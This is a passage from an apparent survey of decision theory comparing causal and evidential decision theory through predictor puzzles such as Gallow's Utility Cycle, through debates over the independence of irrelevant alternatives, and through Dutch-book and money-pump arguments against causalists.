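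Neal doubts that anyone could simulate an unstable deliberation so accurately, since the smallest error might change the outcome. Even if someone could, it wouldn't help two-boxers, because they argue that the choice can't affect what is in the box, and in this version it might. Neal accepts that CDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem too if the predictor works this way.

### What survives of Ahmed's argument

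A causalist who appeals to control can accept the principle for single acts and reject its sequential version without being arbitrary, so Ahmed seems to be wrong that we must accept both principles or reject both.

However, the causalist has to state his argument for two-boxing more carefully. He can tell the one-boxer that two-boxing would have left him $1,000 richer whatever the predictor did, but one can say something similar to a follower of CDT who has just bet on the predictor in Newcomb Insurance. The causalist must therefore add that the one-boxer could have brought about the better outcome by the choice in front of him. Evidentialists already deny that this kind of control should decide the matter when the choice is also evidence about the contents of the box. So Ahmed deprives causalists of an argument that seemed to need no theory of control, but he doesn't show that they are wrong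 about control.

The inconsistency between plans and their steps also remains, at least for the forms of CDT that Schwarz discusses. It is less damaging than it sounds, since in the coin case the inconsistent person ends up richer than the one who can choose a whole plan. Evidentialists may not avoid the charge either. Rothfus (2018), in *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, uses an example from Skyrms to argue that they do little better. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) goes further and claims that, under the assumptions about belief behind these charges, every theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent. If that is right, a causalist who becomes an evidentialist would also have to give up one of the postulates to remove the inconsistency.

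## Utility Cycle: paying to swap one box for another

A follower of CDT who faces Newcomb Insurance carries out a dominated plan, but he may still go home with $125. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a problem in which a causalist also carries out a dominated plan and loses money on average. He calls it Utility Cycle. You must take exactly one of three boxes, A, B and C. The predictor left nothing in the box she expected you to take. She put $100 in the next box and a bill for $100, which you must pay if you take it, in the one after that. (After C comes A again.)

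| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| You take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| You take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

She predicts correctly 80% of the time, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two boxes. The game is like rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who tries to make the same throw as you. B beats A, C beats B, A beats C, and matching throws draw.

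EDT values every box at $0, since the 10% chance of winning $100 cancels the 10% chance of losing it. CDT's values depend on your act probabilities for the three boxes, written a, b and c. Your probability that the predictor expected A is 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c. Since a, b and c add up to 1, this equals 0.1 + 0.7a, and the same reasoning gives 0.1 + 0.7b for B and 0.1 + 0.7c for C. Box A wins $100 if she expected C and loses $100 if she expected B, so:

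U(A) = 100(0.1 + 0.7c) − 100(0.1 + 0.7b) = 70(c − b)

U(B) = 70(a − c)

U(C) = 70(b − a)

If you are sure you will take A, then B is worth $70 and C is worth −$70. If you then settle on B, C looks best, and if you settle on C, A looks best. The three boxes tie only when you are equally likely to take each. So far, the problem has the same structure as Death in Damascus, but with three options instead of two.

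### Removing one box

Now suppose that C is not on offer. You can't take it, so c is 0, but there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected you to. Since b is now 1 − a, the values are:

U(A) = 70a − 70

U(B) = 70a

B is worth $70 more than A, whatever you expect to do. It pays $100 more than A if the predictor expected A or B, which is 90% likely, and $200 less if she expected C, so the expected difference is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70. By the same calculation, C is worth $70 more than B when A is missing, and A is worth $70 more than C when B is missing.

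Deliberating longer won't change these verdicts, because the gap between two boxes doesn't depend on your act probabilities. Gallow derives them from a principle he calls Minimal CDT. Under this principle, if you have two options and CDT would rate one of them higher whichever you chose, you must take that one. Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce accept it despite their disagreements about deliberation, and so do causalists like Gallow who have given up the orthodox formula to make their verdicts stable. A causalist could hardly reject Minimal CDT without also losing their argument for two-boxing.

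But the verdicts seem to conflict with the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives (IIA). As Gallow states it for three options, if X is impermissible in a choice between X and Y, it is also impermissible in a choice between X, Y and Z. Each of the three boxes is impermissible in a choice between it and the next one, so by IIA each is impermissible when all three are on offer. If you may take A from the three boxes, then adding C to a choice between A and B has made A permissible, much as hearing about the fish made the diner order chicken. A causalist can avoid the conflict by saying that the three-way choice is a dilemma with no permissible option, as Harper said of similar cases. That seems hard to accept when the boxes are symmetrical and most people would pick one.

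Another principle relates a single choice to the same choice made in steps. If you may rationally order the steak from a menu of chicken, steak and fish, then you may also rationally decline the fish when the waiter offers it first and will offer the other two dishes only if you decline. Gallow calls this principle normal-form extensive-form equivalence (NEE), although it is weaker than the principle usually called that. It applies only if you are certain that you will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected between steps. Someone who suspects that seeing the steak will make him irrational may have good reason to take the fish.

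A follower of Minimal CDT seems to violate NEE too. If someone offers you A first, and lets you choose between B and C if you decline, you know that you would choose C. You are really choosing between A and C, so you must take A. If the offer of B comes first, with A and C to follow, you know that you would choose A from those two. You are then choosing between B and A, so you must take B. Minimal CDT therefore forbids you to decline either A or B when it comes first. But NEE implies that you may decline at least one of them, depending on what you may choose from all three boxes at once. If you may take B from the three, you may pass up A, so you may decline A when it comes first. If you may not take B, you may pass it up, so you may decline B when it comes first.

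The same reasoning applies to C, so you always take whichever box comes first. Anyone who controls the order of the offers can therefore decide which box you get.

### Causalists who reject IIA

Some causalists respond by denying that rational choices must satisfy IIA. Gallow names two of them, Ralph Wedgwood and David Barnett. Wedgwood's *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, published in 2013, borrows a remark of Gandalf's in *The Lord of the Rings*, that all we have to decide is what to do with the time given to us. You can't affect which state you are in, so you shouldn't prefer an option because it suggests that the state is a good one. You should ask only how the option compares with your other options in the same state. Wedgwood measures this by subtracting a benchmark, written b(K), from the option's payoff in each state K:

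W(X) = Σ P(K | X) · (D(X and K) − b(K))

With two options, the benchmark in each state is the average of their payoffs in that state. The probabilities are conditional on the choice, as in EDT, but the formula still favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the payoff from two-boxing is above the benchmark in both states. In Paul's case, it also ranks not pressing the Psychopath Button above pressing it.

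In Utility Cycle, the three payoffs average $0 in every state. If the benchmark is the average of all the options on offer, each box is worth $0 and you may take any of them. If only A and B are on offer, B is worth $35 and A is worth −$35, so you must take B. Adding C therefore makes A permissible.

Wedgwood accepts this kind of result and gives his own example. Either box B holds $2,000 and boxes A and C are empty, or B is empty, A holds $900 and C holds $1,800. Choosing A or B makes it 90% likely that B is empty, and choosing C makes it 90% likely that B is full. His formula favours A over B, B over C and C over A. He also proposes ignoring any option that another dominates, even weakly. When all three boxes are on offer, this rules out A, because C never holds less than A and sometimes holds more. The simpler of the two rules he suggests for larger menus then picks B over C. So a person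 who would choose A when offered only A and B chooses B when C is also available.

Wedgwood replies that a choice between two boxes is a different situation from a choice among three, and nobody can be in both at once. On his view, a ranking only has to guide you in the situation you are in. He does require that, within one situation, someone who considers only some of the options should rank them as he would if he considered them all. His theory satisfies this because the benchmark stays the same until the options change. This defence is reasonable for someone who makes only one choice, but it doesn't help much when someone chooses among three boxes and then, a minute later, between two of them.

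Rejecting IIA also makes it harder to explain why some extra options shouldn't matter. Suppose an almost perfect predictor has filled two boxes. If she expected you to take the left-hand box, she put $100 in it and $120 in the right-hand box. If she expected you to take the right-hand box, she put $1,000 in the left-hand box and $500 in the right-hand box. Wedgwood's rule for two options recommends the left-hand box, because taking it probably gets you only $20 less than the other box would have, whereas taking the right-hand box probably gets you $500 less. But as he admits, you always have many dreadful options as well, such as giving all your money to the politician you most despise. If we include them in the average, the benchmark falls so far that it is almost the same in both states. Subtracting it then makes little difference to the ranking, and the theory recommends the right-hand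 box, as EDT does.

Wedgwood would ignore dominated options and options you are virtually certain never to choose. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a blog post, illustrates the difficulty with a version of the Psychopath Button. Pressing is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and not pressing is worth 0. A third option, X, is worth −210 to a psychopath and −10 to anyone else, so nobody has any reason to choose it. If X counts towards the average, pressing scores 10 and not pressing scores 0, so by the theory, you should press. The post agrees with Wedgwood that adding an option may sometimes change how two others compare, but argues that adding X clearly shouldn't.

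Ignoring X because it is dominated gives the right answer, but the post questions whether Wedgwood can do this, since his formula can favour a dominated option. In the post's example, you can press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that your twin in another room will do the same as you. Pressing neither gets you $60 whatever your twin does, and pressing green never gets you more than $55. Yet the formula ranks green highest if we include all three options. The post also cites Rachael Briggs's point that X can cause a problem even when it isn't dominated. We can add an extremely improbable state in which X is the best option, and it still seems that X shouldn't affect whether you press the button.

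Barnett's theory, graded ratifiability, raises a similar problem about larger menus. Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, arrived at an equivalent rule for two options before he learned of Barnett's. To apply the rule, you suppose you have just chosen X, update your beliefs about the forecast, and use CDT's formula to work out how much better X is than Y. You then do the same for Y and choose the option with the greater advantage. Pruss imagines a nearly perfect predictor who puts $100 in the box she expects you to take, and a $10 fee for taking box A. If you choose A, you think you are about $90 better off than you would have been with B. If you choose B, you think you are about $110 better off, because A would have been empty and you would still have paid the fee. The rule therefore favors B. Under orthodox CDT, you should take A and pay the $10 if you start out 75% confident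 that you will take A.

Pruss calls the rule gerrymandered and doesn't know how to extend it to three options. Utility Cycle shows why this is hard. If you choose A, you think you are $70 worse off than with B but $70 better off than with C. Each of the other two boxes is likewise $70 worse than one alternative and $70 better than the other. An extended rule has to set aside at least one of these comparisons, and whichever it sets aside, a box that is impermissible in a pair becomes permissible among the three.

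Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, also objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that you may always knowingly choose your best option. Recall the predictor who puts $100 in the left-hand box or $60 in the right-hand box, depending on which she expects you to take, and suppose that she is infallible. If you take the right-hand box, you know that the other is empty, so you know that yours is the better choice. But graded ratifiability forbids you to take it, because an advantage of $60 is smaller than an advantage of $100. *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* replies that orthodox CDT and Spencer's own theory violate the platitude too. If so, the objection gives no reason to prefer one of these theories to another. The objection also doesn't depend on IIA.

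### When an alternative is irrelevant

Gallow would rather keep IIA and deny that C is irrelevant. In his first, uncontroversial example, your boss offers you soda or beer at dinner, and you choose soda to avoid looking like a drunkard. If she offers soda, beer or whiskey, you choose beer, because you also don't want to look strait-laced. You haven't violated IIA, because the offer of whiskey changes what choosing beer would signal and is evidence of how your boss will react to it. The choice between soda and beer is therefore not what Gallow calls a subdecision of the choice among all three, and he thinks IIA should apply only to subdecisions.

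The obvious test for a subdecision is whether each option has the same payoff in each state on both menus, and each state has the same probability given each option. The whiskey fails this test, but box C passes because taking A pays the same for each forecast whether or not C is on offer, and the predictor is equally reliable either way.

Adding C can also change whether A or B looks better to a causalist. With all three boxes available, B is worth 70(1 − 3c) more than A, where c is your probability of taking C. If c is more than one-third, A looks better than B, because you then think it quite likely that the predictor expected C and put the $100 in A. A causalist could therefore apply IIA only when the act probabilities are the same on both menus. But with only A and B on offer, these must add up to 1, so they could match only if you were certain not to take C from the larger menu. IIA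 would then almost never apply to anyone, so satisfying it would be no achievement.

He could instead require that the states have the same overall probabilities on both menus. Gallow objects that these probabilities change as you deliberate, since leaning towards a box is evidence about the forecast. By the end of your deliberation you would face a different decision from the one you began with, and Gallow can't make sense of leaving a decision just by thinking about it.

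Gallow's own proposal adds a condition about preferences, which he calls No New Cycles. You have a pairwise rational preference for X over Y if it would be rational to prefer X in a choice between just those two. The condition makes a new option relevant if it creates a cycle of these preferences that includes the old options. When C joins the menu, A is preferable to C, and C is preferable to B. Gallow thinks this gives you a new reason to prefer A to B. The choice between A and B is therefore not a subdecision of Utility Cycle, so IIA no longer rules out taking A. The same condition blocks the argument from NEE. Gallow thinks you should be indifferent between all three boxes, whatever your act probabilities.

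Gallow can say that only cycles of rational preferences make an option relevant, and that the diner's preferences are not rational. Suppose that he prefers steak to chicken, chicken to fish and fish to steak whenever he has only two dishes to choose from. If any cycle made the fish relevant, his switch to chicken would be excusable. The restriction to rational preferences therefore helps answer the suspicion that the proposal merely exempts CDT from IIA wherever applying IIA would be embarrassing. But it also limits what the proposal can achieve. A critic who thinks that rational preferences never form a cycle will reject CDT's verdicts on the three pairs, and No New Cycles gives him no reason to change his mind. The proposal shows only that a causalist who already accepts those verdicts can accept IIA as well.

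Gallow proves that the two are compatible by showing that his own 2020 theory satisfies both. It compares options in pairs the same way Barnett's does, then combines the results into a single ranking, ignoring a preference only when it belongs to a cycle. Adding an option that creates no cycle therefore does not change the old comparisons.

Orthodox CDT can violate IIA even without a cycle. In Gallow's example, a predictor who is 80% reliable puts $50 in each of boxes F and F* if she expected you to take either of them, and $60 in box G if she expected you to take G. If only F and G are on offer and you start out equally likely to take either, F is worth $25 and G is worth $30, so you should take G. If F* is also on offer and you start out equally likely to take any of the three, you are 60% confident that she expected you to take F or F*. F is then worth $30 and G is worth $24, so adding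 a duplicate of F has made F permissible.

The duplicate makes a difference only because CDT's advice here depends on where your deliberation starts. Schwarz's form of CDT picks the best equilibrium. It recommends G from both menus, since someone who settles on G expects $48 and someone who settles on F expects $40. A causalist who adopts this form avoids this violation without any new account of irrelevance.

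### The assistant's offer

Even if No New Cycles disposes of the charge of inconsistency, a follower of CDT can lose money. Suppose that you don't take a box yourself but tell an assistant which one to fetch. The predictor has forecast the box that the assistant will end up taking. You ask for A. Before leaving, the assistant offers to take B instead for $60, adding that C is no longer available and that this is your last chance to change your mind. You now face a choice between two boxes with these values:

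U(keep A) = 70a − 70

U(switch to B) = 70a − 60

Switching is $10 better, whatever you expect to do, so CDT tells you to pay.

Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help. Gallow supposes you know from the start that the assistant will offer to swap A for B, B for C or C for A, always for $60. Whichever box you ask for, you will later pay to swap it for the next one. The box you end up with has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of containing $100 and a 10% chance of containing the bill. Its contents are worth $0 on average, so after the fee you lose $60 on average.

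You could also have had B for free by asking for it and then refusing to swap it for C. That would have left you exactly $60 better off whatever the predictor had expected. A causalist who faces an expected loss can usually dispute how his critic calculated the expectation, but he can't here, because the comparison holds in every state. With an 80% reliable predictor, he could still make $40 after the fee if he is lucky, but Schwarz notes that an infallible predictor would make the loss certain.

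Someone can profit from this even if the predictor isn't very good. If she is right with probability r and her mistakes are split evenly between the other two boxes, the next box is worth 150r − 50 dollars more than the one you asked for. This difference is positive whenever she does better than random guessing, which is right one time in three. At 40% accuracy the difference is $10, so you would pay $9 to swap.

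Gallow describes another version in which you can pay $60 to change the order of the offers. If you pay, you are offered B first, then a choice between A and C if you decline. If you don't pay, you are offered A first, then a choice between B and C if you decline. Since you take whatever is offered first, you are choosing between B for $60 and A for nothing, and CDT again recommends paying. You could have got B without paying by declining A and then choosing B.

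Followers of EDT never pay to swap boxes. They value each box at $0 and a swap at −$60, so they keep whichever box they asked for and break even on average. In Newcomb's problem, causalists can say that one-boxers are richer because the predictor set out more money for them. That is harder to say here, because one box is empty, one contains $100 and one contains a bill for $100, whatever the predictor expected. Followers of either theory can ask for any of the three and keep it, and Gallow concludes that the causalist's poverty is not due to an unfortunate environment.

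### One person's successive selves

Gallow, who accepts Minimal CDT, admits that he can't explain away the $60 by redefining subdecisions. He points out that evidentialists end up poorer than causalists in some other sequences of choices, but he relies mainly on a comparison with the tragedy of the commons. When several herders share a pasture, each gains by adding another animal, and together they ruin the grass. None has acted irrationally, since none can control the others. Gallow thinks a person who can't bind himself to a later choice is in a similar position. His earlier and later selves face separate decisions and can't coordinate, so a series of rational choices may lead him to a loss he could foresee.

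Gallow allows that some philosophers would reject this picture, because they think someone who has rationally formed a plan should, other things being equal, carry it out. A causalist who agrees can plan to keep the first box and then keep it. Evidentialists can also accept or reject this view of plans, so he thinks the question about plans is independent of the dispute between CDT and EDT.

Schwarz agrees that a bad result doesn't always show that one of the individual choices was irrational, but he thinks Utility Cycle can't be a tragedy of the commons. Herders overgraze a commons because each wants more for himself, and they would stop adding animals if they cared only about the total. In Utility Cycle, your earlier and later selves both care only about the total you take home. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so the usual explanation of the tragedy doesn't apply.

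This objection seems right, and comparing the two selves to the friends who ended up in the pub doesn't answer it, because talking beforehand wouldn't help the two selves. Suppose your earlier self asks for A and leaves your later self a note to keep it. If your later self intends to follow the note, he will be fairly confident that the predictor expected A and put $100 in B, so he will want to pay $60 for B instead of keeping A.

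Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the setup favours followers of EDT in a subtler way. Suppose the predictor is practically infallible. If she foresees that an evidentialist will ask for A and keep it, she leaves A empty. If she foresees that a causalist will ask for A and then switch to B, she puts a bill for $100 in A and leaves B empty. Evidentialists therefore always ask for an empty box, while causalists always ask for the one with the bill. Given that his box contains the bill, the causalist is right to pay $60 to get rid of it.

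Schwarz anticipates the reply that the causalist brought this on himself by asking for that box. He thinks this is false, because the predictor treated the two people differently before either of them did anything. But he grants that, strictly speaking, she didn't give the causalist worse options at the start. This concession weakens the comparison with Newcomb's problem. Once the opaque box was empty, the two-boxer had no way to get the million, whereas the causalist in Schwarz's story could have had the empty box for free by asking for B and keeping it. The predictor's arrangement explains why he finds a bill in the box he asked for, but he could have avoided paying the assistant $60.

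Another question is whether the agent can rationally adopt a plan that he can't rationally carry out. Schwarz finds that if the agent had to settle both choices together, the only equilibrium would be to be evenly undecided between three plans, each of which is to take a different box and keep it. The agent could then rationally end up with any of these plans. But once he has asked for a box, under CDT he should switch.

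Schwarz isn't worried by this, because he thinks there is no rational way to make the initial request, and a plan may well stop being acceptable after an irrational first step. But he seems to calculate the payoffs for that step from the contents of the box you give up rather than the box you get. If we use the contents of the box you get, making each request with equal probability is stable. Every request then has an average value of −$60, and so does remaining undecided. So a causalist who asks for a box at random has made no mistake that we could blame for what follows.

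Gallow stipulates that the predictor's forecasts are equally reliable however the chooser deliberates. If she couldn't foresee how his indecision would end, he would think the $100 equally likely to be in any box and wouldn't pay for a swap.

Schwarz would worry more if the causalist's preference about switching changed when he asked for a box, but Schwarz argues that it doesn't. Suppose the causalist could decide whether to switch before asking for a box. The predictor has already forecast both his request and whether he will switch. If she expected him to switch, the box he will ask for contains the bill and the next one is empty. If she expected him not to switch, the box he will ask for is empty and the next one contains $100. The next box is $100 better either way, so he should already prefer to pay the $60 to switch.

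This makes CDT more consistent over time but makes Gallow's reply less reassuring. Gallow says agents who can bind their future selves escape the loss. On Schwarz's reasoning, however, an agent who could bind himself only on the swap would commit to paying for it. He would have to fix both choices at once to avoid the fee. In the coin version of Newcomb Insurance, the causalist had some excuse for his inconsistency, because choosing one step at a time left him richer than choosing a whole plan. Here he loses $60 by choosing one step at a time and would break even by choosing a whole plan.

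## Bookmakers without foresight, and what a sure loss proves

In Utility Cycle, a causalist pays to swap boxes because the predictor has filled them so that each looks worse than the next. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski sketched a more general way to take money from causalists, and he published a more rigorous version in October 2020. It requires an act that CDT and EDT value differently, and a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent does. Just before the agent chooses, the bookmaker sells him a bet on how that act would turn out. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for less.

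### A bet bought for $2 and sold for $1

Suppose the predictor again puts $100 in whichever of two boxes she expects you to leave behind. She is 90% reliable, and you have deliberated until you are equally likely to take either box. Each box then has a 50% chance of containing the money, so CDT values taking the left-hand one at $50. EDT values it at $10, because if you take that box, it has only a 10% chance of containing the money.

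The bookmaker offers you a bet for $2. If you take the left-hand box, he will pay you $50 minus whatever it contains, so you win $50 if it is empty and lose $50 if it is full. If you take the right-hand box, the bet is void. You aren't choosing a box yet, so you treat your choice like any other future event. There is a 50% chance that you will take the left-hand box, and if you do, it is 90% likely to be empty. The bet is worth 0.5 · (0.9 · 50 − 0.1 · 50), or $20, so you buy it.

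Now you choose a box, and the bookmaker offers you $1 for the bet. Under CDT, the left-hand box is 50% likely to be full whether or not you take it, so the bet is worth nothing if you take that box. It is also worth nothing if you take the other one. You should therefore sell under CDT, and you end up $1 poorer than if you had ignored the bookmaker, whichever box you take and whatever the predictor expected.

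Leaning towards one box at the last moment doesn't help. If you keep the bet and take the left-hand box, you get exactly $50. If you sell the bet, you get $1 and can take whichever box looks better. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $50 because the money is in one of the two.

The bookmaker can do the same with any act X. If the CDT value U(X) is higher than the EDT value V(X), the bet pays U(X) minus whatever X brings you. If V(X) is higher, the bet pays whatever X brings you minus U(X). Before the choice, the bet is worth P(X) times the difference between the two values. During the choice, its CDT value is zero. The amount the bookmaker can take is therefore proportional to P(X).

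### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that X has a positive probability just before you choose. Otherwise a bet conditional on X is worth nothing to you, and V(X) is undefined, since you can't condition on something with zero probability.

Demski also assumes that the bookmaker doesn't disturb the original problem. The bookmaker's second offer splits each act into two versions, one in which you sell the bet and one in which you keep it, and together these must be as probable as the act was before. Buying the bet must not influence which act you choose or anything else you care about, and your winnings must add to what the act brings you. Ordinary Dutch books rely on similar assumptions, such as that a bet on rain doesn't affect whether it rains. One critic replied that you may well change what you do if you have a bet on it, in which case the argument only limits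 how far the two values can differ. Demski would make the stakes a thousand times smaller, but admits that even a tiny stake could decide between two tied acts. The two boxes do tie, but selling the bet adds the same $1 to each.

The timing of the offers also matters. You have to evaluate the first with your ordinary probabilities, because you aren't choosing yet, and the second with CDT's formula, because selling the bet is part of the choice. CDT is a rule for choosing and not for forming beliefs, and one reader thought this argument confused the two. But CDT applies to the second sale because you choose whether to make it.

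You learn nothing between the two offers, and Demski adds that learning something wouldn't excuse the loss. Buying a bet and selling it at a loss after bad news may be sensible, but it isn't sensible to buy one that you will want to sell at a loss whatever the news. The bookmaker needs to know only U(X), V(X) and P(X), all of which you know too, so he isn't cheating.

### How far CDT must agree with EDT

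Demski uses "CDT" for any theory that values an act by what would happen if the agent did it, and concludes that this value should equal the EDT value whenever the act has a positive probability. He doesn't conclude that EDT is correct, and thinks that Troll Bridge, a puzzle about agents who reason about proofs of their own behaviour, favours a causal theory with matching values over EDT.

This leaves causalists free to take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. If someone is certain that he will two-box, CDT and EDT give two-boxing the same value. They value one-boxing differently, but he is sure he won't do that, so the bookmaker can't exploit the difference. Demski's argument about acts with zero probability is weaker. The bookmaker can pay the agent to accept a bet conditional on such an act, and CDT will then rank doing the act and paying to cancel the bet above doing the act and keeping the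 bet. But the agent does neither, so the bookmaker doesn't collect.

A causalist who is slightly unsure what he will choose can lose much more. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that he will one-box, and that the predictor is 90% reliable. He then thinks there is a 10.8% chance that the predictor expected one-boxing, so CDT values one-boxing at $108,000, while EDT values it at $900,000. A bet on the difference is worth 1% of $792,000 to him, or $7,920. He might pay $7,000 for it and then sell it for a dollar as he reaches for both boxes.

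Whether he loses the money depends on where the 1% comes from. The best objection in the discussion of Demski's argument concerns agents whose uncertainty comes from slips. If the causalist's hand slips and he takes only the opaque box, he may also have failed to carry out his decision to sell the bet, which then pays him $792,000 on average. So he sells the bet only when it would have been void, and has bought something like insurance against accidents. If he sells the bet first and his hand slips afterwards, selling was a mistake, but a causalist who treats slips as events outside his control wouldn't have sold.

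Demski replies that a decision theory should give good advice to all agents, including those who don't reliably follow it, and that CDT advises the agent to make the losing trades. This doesn't seem to answer the second half of the objection, since a causalist who takes slips into account would get different advice. But with the two boxes, you are undecided because CDT gives you no reason to prefer either one, not because you might slip, so the argument works much better there than in Newcomb's problem.

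The critic who raised the point about slips also considered an agent who is unsure what he will do only because he expects to learn something before he acts. If the terms of the bet use the CDT value he assigns today, what he learns may give him a good reason to keep the bet. If they use the value he will assign tomorrow, he won't buy the bet, because it would be worth something only if he then chose an act that looked worse than another. Demski replies that his argument applies only to acts that are still uncertain immediately before the decision, when the agent has nothing more to learn.

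### An offer you can see coming

A more basic problem is that you have to know about the second offer in advance for the test to be fair, and if you know that you will sell the bet for $1, you won't pay $2 for it.

The bookmaker can get around this by making the second offer whether or not you accept the first. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) describes a similar repair, which he credits to Tom Dougherty. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple will pay 10 cents for each swap to a pie he prefers. In the usual story he starts with one pie, so he can avoid the later swaps by refusing the first. Dougherty gives him one pie of each kind, so that all three swaps are available whatever he does, and he loses 30 cents.

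In the same way, the bookmaker can announce that when you choose a box, he will pay you $1 to take the other side of the $50 bet. Under CDT, that side is also worth nothing to you, so you will accept the dollar even if you didn't buy the original bet. You can foresee this, and you expect it to cost you $20. Buying the original bet now for $2 cancels that loss, so you buy it. You are then certain to finish $1 down, even though you knew about both offers from the start and could have refused them. You pay the $2 for the same reason that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays 20 cents on Monday, to protect yourself from a choice you expect to make later.

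### Players who think alike

Demski's bookmaker doesn't predict anything, but in these examples a predictor still fills the boxes. An answer to the forum question *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* proposes a game with no predictor. A large number of causalists each say "Sensible" or "Exceptional". Anyone who says "Sensible" gets $1. Everyone who gives the majority's answer then loses $2, and everyone else gains $2.

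| | Most say "Sensible" | Most say "Exceptional" |
|---|---|---|
| You say "Sensible" | −$1 | $3 |
| You say "Exceptional" | $2 | −$2 |

In a large crowd, your answer won't change the majority answer. Let m be your probability that most players say "Sensible". CDT then values "Sensible" at 3 − 4m dollars and "Exceptional" at 4m − 2. Both are worth 50 cents when m is 5/8, and at any other m one of them is worth more. A causalist will therefore play even if he can stay out for free. But if all the players estimate m in the same way, they will all give the same answer, and each will lose $1 or $2. The other players' choices play the same role here as the forecast in the Adversarial Offer.

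The house needs the players to be quite similar. It makes a profit if more than two-thirds of them say "Sensible" or more than 60% say "Exceptional", but if they split about evenly, it pays them an average of 50 cents each. According to the proposal, players might drift towards an even split after enough rounds, but the house would probably have made a lot of money by then.

The loss is certain in a game from Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. You and a clone each have a box. A fair coin toss determines whether both boxes contain $60 each or both are empty. If you open yours, you keep any money inside. You pay $40 if you open an empty box, and another $40 if your clone does. You can also spend $65 on a bet that pays $140 if the boxes are empty. (The post describes this bet the wrong way round, but the correct payout can be worked out from its figures.) Opening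 your box is worth $10 more on average than leaving it shut, whatever your clone does, so CDT tells you to open it and buy the bet. If your clone also opens hers, you lose $5 however the coin landed. A pair of evidentialists would buy the bet, leave the boxes shut and gain $5 each on average.

Schwarz defends the causalist. Once the causalist's clone opens her box, he can't do better than lose $5, since leaving his own box shut would lose him $15 on average. With an evidentialist partner, he would gain $15 on average. This seems a good reply for a single player, who can't decline the loss. It works less well in the forum's game if players may stay out, because anyone who stays out keeps his money whatever the others say.

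Schwarz gets the same payoffs with one person by using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, her probability for heads should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3. Each time she wakes, she can pay $40 for a bet that returns $100 if the coin landed heads.

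If Beauty is a halfer and a causalist, she buys, because buying now doesn't affect what she does on any other day. She gains $60 on heads and loses $80 on tails. Adding the $65 bet, which pays $140 on tails, gives her a sure loss of $5. She could have avoided this by refusing every bet, but at each awakening she can't control what she does at the other. Schwarz concludes that she is right to buy. Becoming a thirder may not help her, because *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book against causalists who are thirders. The paper blames CDT for letting her decision depend on the value of outcomes she knows to be impossible.

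### The loss or the double valuation

Whether any of these losses proves that the agent is irrational depends on what a Dutch book is supposed to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with the view that the loss itself is the fault. The agent may never meet a bookmaker or may refuse to bet, and a small certain loss can be better than the risk of a large one. Someone could also reverse the bets and guarantee the agent a profit, which Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. Hájek shows that the arguments from sure loss and sure gain no longer cancel out if we assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Even so, the possibility of a sure gain makes it hard to call someone irrational merely because a sure loss is possible.

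Demski's causalist can profit in the same way. Before the choice, a friend could pay him $21 to take the other side of the bet, and then, during the choice, pay him a cent to cancel it.

On another view, which Brian Skyrms finds in Frank Ramsey's original remarks, the bookmaker only illustrates a fault that the bettor already has. Someone who violates the laws of probability will choose differently depending on how his options are presented. Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. The man with the rain tickets will pay $1.20 for the pair if he buys them one at a time, but only $1 if he buys them together. If he refused to bet, he would avoid losing money, but his valuations would still be inconsistent.

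This view is more plausible, but it requires the agent to value the same thing in two ways. Two bets that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but not on both. Schwarz similarly argues that someone who cares about the net result of all his transactions has no obvious reason to accept every bet in the book. Someone who is unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem because he hasn't heard about the proof is also open to a sure loss, but he needn't have valued anything in two ways.

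Demski's causalist values one bet at $20 before the choice and at nothing during it. An evidentialist will say that this is the same bet, with the same payments in the same circumstances. The causalist can answer that before the choice he asked how the bet would probably turn out if he ended up taking the left-hand box, whereas during the choice he asked what taking that box would cause. So the second view of Dutch books doesn't refute him by itself, but it does mean he has to justify the change in how he values the bet. Schwarz's clones are in a better position, since neither has to change how she values anything.

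### Incoherence that no bookmaker can exploit

Hedden argues that you can violate the axioms of probability without being open to any Dutch book. The usual Dutch book argument assumes that if your probability for a proposition is x, you will take either side of a bet on it at the matching price. Hedden points out that you needn't unless your probabilities for the proposition and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove.

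Suppose that your probability for some necessary truth is 0.8, and someone offers you a bet that costs you 20 cents if it is true and pays you 80 cents if it is false. If your probability for its negation is 0.2, you value the bet at zero, so you may accept it, and if you do, you will certainly lose 20 cents. If your probability for the negation is 0.1, you are less coherent, because your two probabilities no longer sum to 1, but you value the bet at −0.8 · 20 + 0.1 · 80, or −8 cents, so you refuse it and lose nothing.

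Hedden extends this to a complete set of probabilities for three possible worlds.

| Proposition | Its probability | Probability of its negation |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 is actual | 0.7 | 0 |
| World 1 or world 2 is actual | 0.8 | 0 |
| World 1 or world 3 is actual | 0.8 | 0 |
| One of the three is actual | 0.9 | 0 |

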